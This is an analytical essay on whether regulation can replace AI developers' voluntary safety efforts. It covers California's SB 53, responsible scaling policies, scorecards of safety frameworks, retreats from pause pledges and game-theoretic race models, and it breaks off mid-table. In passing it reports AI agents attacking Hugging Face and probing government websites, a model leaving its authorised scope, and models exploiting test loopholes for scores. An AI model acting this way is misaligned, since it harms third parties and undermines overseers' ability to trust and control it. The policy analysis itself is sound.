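# Whether mandatory regulation can replace voluntary corporate attention to catastrophic risk from advanced AI

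## What it would mean for law to replace voluntary attention

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A small number of firms develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of these firms take precautions against catastrophe that no law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or publishing the conditions under which they would stop developing it. A firm's voluntary attention to catastrophic risk is whatever it does about that risk beyond its legal duties. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have begun to turn parts of this attention into binding obligations. A separate and harder question is whether they could turn all of it into law, so that the public no longer had to rely on any firm's good will.

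### Models, thresholds and safety frameworks

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, reserves the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition says "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will turn out to be dangerous, so precautions have to start before anyone has found the danger.

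That definition is too vague for a statute, as its authors admitted. Legislators have instead used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that 10^26 operations was more than any training run had used so far. A compute threshold has the advantage that developers can know before training starts whether they will exceed it. But computation is only a proxy for danger, since better data or algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation.

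Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, damage in the billions of dollars, or lasting loss of human control over AI. Each statute sets its own threshold. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

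Some of the people who build these models are thinking of harms much larger than California's threshold for catastrophic risk. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. An accident that kills 60 people and the end of civilisation can both meet California's threshold, but the law would have to handle them very differently, because courts could still award damages after the accident but not after civilisation had ended.

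A safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. The general idea owes much to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the research organisation METR published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. According to METR, a good policy specifies which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe, which protections the firm needs at each level, how it will test for early warnings, what it will do if its protections are inadequate for a model's capabilities, and how outsiders can tell whether it is following the policy. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and prevent anyone from stealing the model. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to refrain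 from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as best it could and stop developing similar models until its security improved.

### From pledges to statutes

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts fifteen companies that promised the American government in 2023 to test new models internally and externally and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) described these promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit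 2024* (2024) went further. Signatories undertook to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds of intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had published no framework. Binding law followed, with the EU's AI Act and then SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and which Wharton's *SB 53* describes as the first American statute aimed squarely at AI safety. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual third-party compliance audits from 2028. Federal policy is still mostly voluntary. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills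 yet* (2026), but none was law as of early December 2026.

### The replacement argument

The case for thinking that law could take over the whole job is short enough to set out in three lines.

1. Protection against catastrophe comes from what firms do, whatever their reasons for doing it.
2. Law can require firms to do those things.
3. So law can protect the public even when firms do not care about catastrophe.

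Premise 1 has much in its favor. Encryption protects a model's weights from a thief equally well whether the firm installed it out of conscience or out of fear of a fine. The premise seems weaker for acts whose quality depends on effort, such as testing. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a foundation model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test it exhaustively, and that users keep finding abilities the developer missed. One early discovery was that models became much better at solving problems when asked to reason step by step. A firm that wants to find dangers will look in places no rule mentions, while one that only wants a certificate will run just the listed tests. Because the two firms still differ in what they do, this is a problem for premise 2 rather than premise 1.

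Law can replace voluntary attention only if it gets firms to do what it requires even when they would rather not. A legislature can require any act it can write down, but that doesn't mean firms will do it.

The natural test case is an indifferent firm, an imagined developer that cares about a catastrophe only because of its own losses and obeys the law only when doing so is profitable. Such a firm is not malicious. It would guard its model weights quite carefully because they are worth a lot of money, and it would prefer not to cause a disaster that bankrupts it.

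A little algebra shows how much the law would have to supply. Say that a safeguard costs the firm *C*. If the firm leaves it out, a regulator will notice with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*. The safeguard also lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *q*, and in that catastrophe the firm itself would lose *L*. The indifferent firm installs the safeguard only if

*pF* + *qL* > *C*.

A firm that cared about other people would add a term, *qH*, where *H* is the harm to everyone else. For a catastrophe, *H* may be thousands of times larger than *L*. For law to fully replace voluntary attention, the legal term, *pF*, would have to give an indifferent firm the incentive that *qH* gives a conscientious one. Suppose the safeguard costs $300 million in delay, the firm's own expected loss without it is $50 million, and the chance of detection is one in ten. The penalty would then have to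 exceed $2.5 billion for the firm to adopt the safeguard.

Imagining a developer that is indifferent to catastrophic risk is a way to test whether a law can replace voluntary attention, even if no real developer is that indifferent. If the law protects the public only when the developer already cares, it has not replaced that attention.

### Replacement in full, in part, or not at all

People who say that regulation can or cannot "replace" corporate responsibility often mean different things. Full replacement would mean that an indifferent firm under a well-made law protects the public at least as well as an attentive firm with no such law.

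Partial replacement is more modest, in that the law makes every firm take some protective measures and leaves others to good will. Even weak laws might achieve this. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* gives mandatory safety testing a small chance of catching a catastrophic flaw, and rates published test results and whistleblower protection as more promising because they would make an early warning harder to miss.

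On the complementary view, law depends on firms that are already trying to make their models safe. It gives them a common standard, exposes laggards and keeps the government informed, but someone inside the company still has to care about safety. SB 53 mostly fits this description. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but lets them decide what counts as a dangerous capability and which safeguards are enough. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. California's legislators did not claim that the law would do more than complement developers' own efforts, and their findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

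Full replacement is the interesting claim, and it depends on six conditions.

1. The law imposes the right duties. Effort spent on the wrong hazard protects nobody. The essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* makes this the central task, on the ground that substantial regulation will probably arrive by default and the open question is whether it will be well aimed.
2. Somebody can state those duties, in terms a firm can follow and a court can apply. "Encrypt the weights" passes easily. "Look hard for dangers nobody has thought of" does not.
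3. A regulator can check compliance. This includes compliance during internal use, when a company trains, tests or runs a model on its own premises, perhaps months before the public hears of it.
4. Breach costs the firm more than compliance, as in the inequality above, or else the government can simply issue a stop order, a binding instruction to halt a model's training, use or release. In April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no institution could compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment.
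5. The law reaches every developer that matters. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMa model in 2023, and how users had posted them on multiple websites within a week. Whoever downloads such a file may sit far outside the jurisdiction that regulated its maker.
6. The law arrives before the harm does. An essay in Lawfare presses this point for irreversible harms: by the time a court can work out what went wrong, there may be nothing left to remedy. Its preferred answer is rules that bite in advance, such as evaluations before deployment, from a body that can update them without waiting for Congress.

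Enforcing a useless duty perfectly makes the public no safer, and neither does a perfect duty that binds only half the industry. Full replacement therefore needs all six conditions at once, though strength in some can make up for weakness in others. A regulator who rarely catches anyone can compensate with larger penalties, at least until the penalty exceeds what the firm is worth. A licence also helps, because the firm has to produce its evidence before it may act, so the official does not have to look for a violation afterwards.

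### What the early advocates of regulation claimed

Much of the debate about safety frameworks dates from the second half of 2023, and the people who designed them were blunt about their limits. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies, argued that October that they are no substitute for regulation. His reasons were that some developers will not adopt them, that those that do are unlikely to face adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than developers will choose for themselves. He expected the policies to make good regulation more likely, and he thought that very good ones, well implemented, might cut the risk roughly tenfold. But he thought even a tenth of that risk was too much for private companies to impose.

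That last reason for regulation complicates the idea of replacement. If voluntary attention already falls short of what the public is owed, a law could match it and still be inadequate. A law could also require less than the most careful firm already does on one duty, such as searching for unknown dangers, and more than any firm does on another.

METR agreed with Christiano. After readers worried that its post would be read as an argument against legislation, it revised the text in October 2023 to say of the policies that "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It saw them as a testbed in which firms could work out which evaluations to run and how to respond to the results before governments made anything compulsory. METR also allowed that, in some scenarios, a cautious developer might keep scaling if it judged that competitors were creating unacceptable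 risk and it had exhausted every other remedy. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. A voluntary policy with that clause can lapse just when competition is most intense. Christiano's complaint about adoption stems from the same weakness in voluntary policies.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest account of what the law would need. They started from three features of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open publication. Rules that apply only when someone uses AI in a hospital or a power station therefore come too late. The paper called for a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcing compliance.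 The weakest enforcement option it described was voluntary certification, which it judged would probably not be enough. A stronger option was a supervisory authority that could investigate, publicise violations and impose fines. The strongest was to require a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps another to develop it, since a model can be stolen or used internally before any release. The paper cited the rules for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens as precedents for licensing development.

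They also thought licensing was justified only for activities with a real potential for large-scale harm, and that it might have been too burdensome for the risks posed by the models of 2023. They warned that rules made hastily could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that companies could capture a regulator that lacked expertise. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which makes it notable that the paper concluded self-regulation was unlikely to be sufficient.

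These writers all argue that voluntary attention cannot replace law, but this does not show that law can replace voluntary attention. Both may be necessary, as a car needs both brakes and an alert driver. Inferring the second claim from the first may have practical consequences. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, describes policymakers in Washington who think that the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who say that regulation will fix the problem.

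### Self-policing and the fear of paperwork

President Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing", and the accord he signed with six technology chiefs in September 2026 relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, according to AP. A reasonable argument for this approach is that firms acting voluntarily can try different methods, keep to one standard across many countries, and aim at something other than minimising legal risk, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes.

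Breaking a voluntary promise can also have consequences for a company. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* dismissed voluntary policies as unenforceable and exposed to the profit motive. A reader with experience of such schemes in other industries objected in a comment that a company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. The reader added that large bureaucracies find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. The objection is fair, but liability for deceptive advertising itself depends on law, and an indifferent firm can avoid most of these consequences by promising very little.

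Another defence of self-policing is that governments cannot be trusted to manage AI risk. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts on its own against human interests. The second claim looks wrong today, because SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophes it covers, and the bills now before Congress would let officials block dangerous models. The worry about organised interests is harder to dismiss, and Anderljung and colleagues shared it when they warned that regulation can entrench incumbents.

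The most awkward objection to the replacement argument is that law produces only paperwork if firms are not themselves committed to safety. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* comes close to this objection in a story about an engineer whose manager asks whether an invented federal agency has approved the risk assessment for a new model, because the company cannot launch without it. The essay argues that regulations will almost certainly be misdirected, and that misdirected regulations reduce effort on real safety. Its stories are meant to illustrate a pattern, not to predict events, so they cannot establish how often this would happen.

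Still, the mechanism is plausible, especially for an indifferent firm. If asked for a risk assessment, such a firm will do only as much work as it needs to pass. The objection is therefore strong against a statute that lets each developer write its own plan. It is weaker against a stop order, which a firm cannot satisfy by writing a document, or against a licensing scheme like the one in the MONITOR Act, which according to Hashim and colleagues would require official approval before a developer could release an advanced model. But the official needs evidence to judge the model, and if most of it comes from the developer's own tests, the indifferent firm still decides how thoroughly to look for dangers.

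## What firms do voluntarily and how competition weakens it

Firms' voluntary efforts currently provide most of the governance of advanced AI, and law would have to match them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls them "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems in existence". These efforts are patchier than the firms' public statements suggest, and during 2026 they weakened in some respects and strengthened in others.

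### What the frameworks promise

Most safety frameworks start with tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests are easy to do badly. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed after extra training or with better tools, so the developer has to try to draw the ability out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. OpenAI earned 90% for its account of how it would draw out a model's abilities, while five companies scored zero. Only Anthropic tied the timing of its tests to both the calendar and growth in training computation. Seven companies gave little or no schedule.

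To prevent misuse, OpenAI's framework sets three targets: the model should resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), the company should detect harmful use, and only vetted users should have access to the riskiest functions. No company committed to a numerical target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The highest overall score for safeguards against misuse was 40%.

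The top scores were higher for security against theft. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards. xAI scored zero for writing only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on decades of ordinary cybersecurity, whereas nobody has comparable experience in preventing a chatbot from teaching biology to someone who might misuse it.

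Pausing would hurt a firm more than any other commitment in its framework, and companies word the conditions for it carefully. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but did not mention withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model exactly as dangerous as a competitor's would not count. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". These three and Anthropic shared the top score of 50%, while most of the others scored 25% or less.

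Safety research covers problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, especially the loss of human control over a model. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic committed to making a positive case that its models were safe but didn't explain how it would build one. These statements probably describe the state of the science honestly, but they give outsiders very little to hold either company to.

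Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. This matters for the replacement argument because looking for dangers that no rule mentions was supposed to distinguish a conscientious firm from an indifferent one. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a team to identify new categories of risk, but the current one does not. Firms may still look for unknown risks without promising to. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in a 2022 research paper, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell from its framework whether the practice had continued. A law that merely copied the frameworks would therefore leave out the search for unknown risks, which is hardest to get from an indifferent firm.

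### How well the firms score

Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them. A company could score well by promising a process that proved useless, or badly because it did excellent work in private. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite having promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

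*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* looked instead at whether companies had publicly shown that they were keeping their 2023 promises. It covered the fifteen original signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point for each one a company met, based on evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the assessments and depends most on opinion. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey up to 3 June 2026, and weighted the evidence as they saw fit.

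| Assessment | What it graded | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Written frameworks, 12 companies | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Public evidence of kept promises, 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Mean, 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Future of Life Institute | Overall safety practice, 9 companies | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D- | Mistral, F |

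OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study and 33% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, and both scores are defensible. The White House study gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues compared the young AI industry with industries that have managed lethal hazards for decades, and they say low scores may be natural at this stage. The assessments agree much more on rankings, with Anthropic and OpenAI taking the top two places in all of them.

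The White House study suggests which promises firms keep. Every company reported what its models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for all the risks named in the commitments, and only those two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. On the security of model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its company scores imply the lower figure.) Some of those zeros are unfair, because several signatories mostly do not develop models and publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves.

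The White House study also cannot show what the commitments caused. Companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe development, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership may have made them more careful, but it seems at least as likely that careful companies joined. The researchers asked that future commitments require firms to say what they had changed, because otherwise nobody can tell the effect of a promise from what the firm would have done anyway.

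The *AI Safety Index* gives its lowest grades for existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that humans might be unable to control. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, so readers may discount its grades somewhat, but they are consistent with the 6% median that Stelling and colleagues reached by a different method.

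Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes board committees and auditors, where the combined best practice scored 75% and the typical company 20%. In risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and proving that a model stays below it, the combined best practice scored only 39%. A legislature could therefore do a lot of good by requiring every firm to match its most careful competitor on governance. Firms have much less to copy on risk analysis, and a statute cannot require methods that nobody has invented.

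### The promises that firms took back

Companies have also weakened several of their voluntary commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils responsible for safety decisions and added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors have already created. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or just wants commitments that are easier to meet.

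Anthropic made the most significant retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute urged the company to restore the pledge.

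According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of these firms had made their restraint depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the institute's panel, went further and said that companies were now planning to release systems even if they were demonstrably unsafe. The evidence about pledges does not support a claim that strong, because a company that drops its promise to pause may still pause.

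### Restraint in 2026

Some companies have paused or slowed some of their work. By early June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had limited its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies, although it had just added another 150 organisations. After its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also had incidents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

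OpenAI paused again in late September, after its agents had probed American government websites, according to AP. That month it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, and no statute required it. But the delay was short. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

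Firms did not do all of this out of conscience. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited an early preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. Officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. The companies chose the summer pauses themselves, but only after embarrassing accidents. Even an indifferent firm might stop for a few weeks after its agents broke into another company, to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. The law may also explain part of the recent activity, since the Future of Life Institute notes that five leading companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

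Firms also have a commercial reason to provide some kinds of safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, of how often models exploit a loophole to get a good score without completing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Customers have an obvious reason to prefer a model that rarely does this. They gain much less from safeguards that stop strangers from making chemical or biological weapons, and according to the tracker, those safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

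The record of 2026 therefore shows that firms do not always put profit first. They will bear real costs, especially after something has gone wrong. But they are much less willing to bind themselves in advance, and their most common excuse is the behaviour of competitors, so the record does not support the view that the public can rely on them.

### Why a careful firm might cut corners

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI turns out well with probability equal to the winner's *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and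 otherwise causes a catastrophe.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its competitor can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the competitor, because that is its chance of winning without a catastrophe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The competitor stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

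*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt a rival to overtake it. This level is *s* = *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity, or complete safety if *d* is larger than *e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

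This result closely fits Anthropic's revised policy. In the model, the precautions a leader can take without being overtaken grow in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic reportedly no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Although each team would prefer the race to end safely, it gives up some safety because it expects the other to win otherwise.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it has to sacrifice to catch up. This only partly weakens the case for transparency laws, because the harmful information is about capabilities. The model does not include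 information about whether competitors have kept their precautions, which could reassure a firm.

The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and share the market. It leaves out customers who value reliable products, employees who might resign, and government. Competition also cannot explain why companies in the same market behave so differently. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's measures to reduce risk at 41% and xAI's at 5%, although both companies were competing with OpenAI at the time.

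### Two firms and a penalty

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how a law could change the outcome. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If they behave alike, they split it evenly. If only one cuts its precautions, it wins 80% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if neither firm cuts its precautions, 6% if one does and 10% if both do, and each firm loses 200 if one occurs.

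If both firms keep their precautions, each expects half the prize minus 2% of 200, or 50 − 4 = 46. If one firm cuts its precautions, it expects 80 − 12 = 68 and the careful firm expects 20 − 12 = 8. If both cut them, each expects 50 − 20 = 30. Each cell of the table lists firm A's payoff first.

| | B keeps its precautions | B cuts its precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its precautions** | 46, 46 | 8, 68 |
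| **A cuts its precautions** | 68, 8 | 30, 30 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Firm A does better by cutting its precautions whether or not Firm B cuts its own. If B keeps its precautions, A gets 68 by cutting and 46 by not cutting. If B cuts, A gets 30 by cutting and 8 by not cutting. The same is true of B, so both firms cut and get 30 each, although they would have got 46 each if both had kept their precautions.

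In both comparisons, the firm gains 22 by cutting. A law that imposed an expected penalty above 22 would therefore make precautions the better choice for each firm, whatever it expected the other to do. If a regulator caught only one violation in ten, the penalty for each violation caught would have to exceed 220, which is more than twice the prize. The law would also have to apply to both firms. If it reached only A, A would keep its precautions and earn 8, while B would cut its own and earn 68.

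Here the law helps firms that want to be careful. A chief executive who cannot safely promise to pause alone may welcome a rule that makes everyone pause. The risk of being the only careful firm, with a payoff of 8, also explains why voluntary pledges tend to contain exceptions for competition. Stelling and colleagues cite an argument from the Frontier Model Forum that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. The forum is right about the incentive, but if every firm uses the others as its standard, one firm that weakens its safeguards allows all the rest to do the same.

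### Could the firms simply agree?

Both firms in the example would prefer 46 to 30, so in principle they could agree, without legislation, to keep their precautions and punish whoever broke the agreement. Firms that compete repeatedly in the same market can sometimes sustain such an agreement, because a firm that cheats loses its competitors' future cooperation. But they must be able to detect cheating, and current frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate" so often that even a well-informed competitor would struggle to tell when a firm had broken one.

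The closest thing to an industry agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the document at length, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to have a board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

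Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*) and created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves each company much room to decide what an audit means (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). None of the four undertakings sets a condition under which a firm would have to stop training a model or withhold it.

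The Center for AI Safety judged in *AISN #83* that the accord did not go much further than existing commitments, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to embed outside evaluators. That is true of these two leaders, but it perhaps understates what the accord asks of the other firms. The frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that Stelling and colleagues examined contained little or nothing about a board committee for risk. If those companies keep their word, the accord will bring them closer to the industry's best practice. But it adds no penalty, so a firm in the two-firm example that gained 22 by cutting its precautions before the signing would still gain 22 afterwards.

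The accord's most useful provision may be a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for firms to slow the pace of development together, and has said that the government would first need to grant them a narrow waiver from antitrust law. According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making private agreements that harm their customers, and an agreement to slow development looks very much like one. Whether the accord protects such talks is unclear. A statute that imposed the same pace on everyone would make the private agreement unnecessary, and the accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

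### What the firms would leave out of the bargain

The two-firm example has so far counted only the firms' own losses. Suppose a catastrophe also costs the public 10,000. The public's expected loss is then 1,000 (10% of 10,000) if both firms cut their precautions, and 200 if both keep them. An agreement between the firms to keep their precautions, or a law that enforced one, would therefore be worth 800 to the public.

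It would still leave the public with an expected loss of 200, twice the entire prize the firms are competing for, and the firms have no reason to reduce that loss further. If an extra precaution cost each firm 10 and lowered the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, each firm would save only 2 in expected losses. Neither would propose it and both would vote against it, even though it would save the public 100. A law that only holds firms to standards they would have agreed on among themselves, or to frameworks they wrote, would never include this precaution.

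Concern for the public could lead firms to take precautions where the bargain does not. When a firm cuts its precautions in the example, it raises the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points and the public's expected loss by 400, for a private gain of 22. A firm that gave the public's losses even 6% of the weight it gives its own would refuse to cut, whatever its competitor did. The extra precaution has a net cost of 8 to each firm. If either firm could lower the risk by half a percentage point alone, it would have to weigh the public's losses at about 18% of its own before paying for the precaution. An indifferent firm gives those losses no weight, so the law would have to specify the precaution and make the firm pay for it.

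## Which duties the law would have to impose

Existing laws include many of the precautions a careful firm takes, though not all of them, and seldom in a form that would bind an indifferent firm. A law can require a precaution directly, as a building code requires a fire door. It can also require a firm to describe its own approach and follow it, but a firm that wants to do little can then comply by describing a minimal approach.

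### What five laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) anticipated. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply. Only these two of the five are in force.

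The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

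The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is only a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

In the table, "own plan" means that a large developer chooses its own approach but must publish it in a safety framework and comply with that framework.

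| Precaution | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Article 55 and Code | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027, partly from 2028 | Article 55 in force, Code voluntary | Proposed |
| Risk assessment before training | No duty | No duty | No duty | Covers risks from development | No duty |
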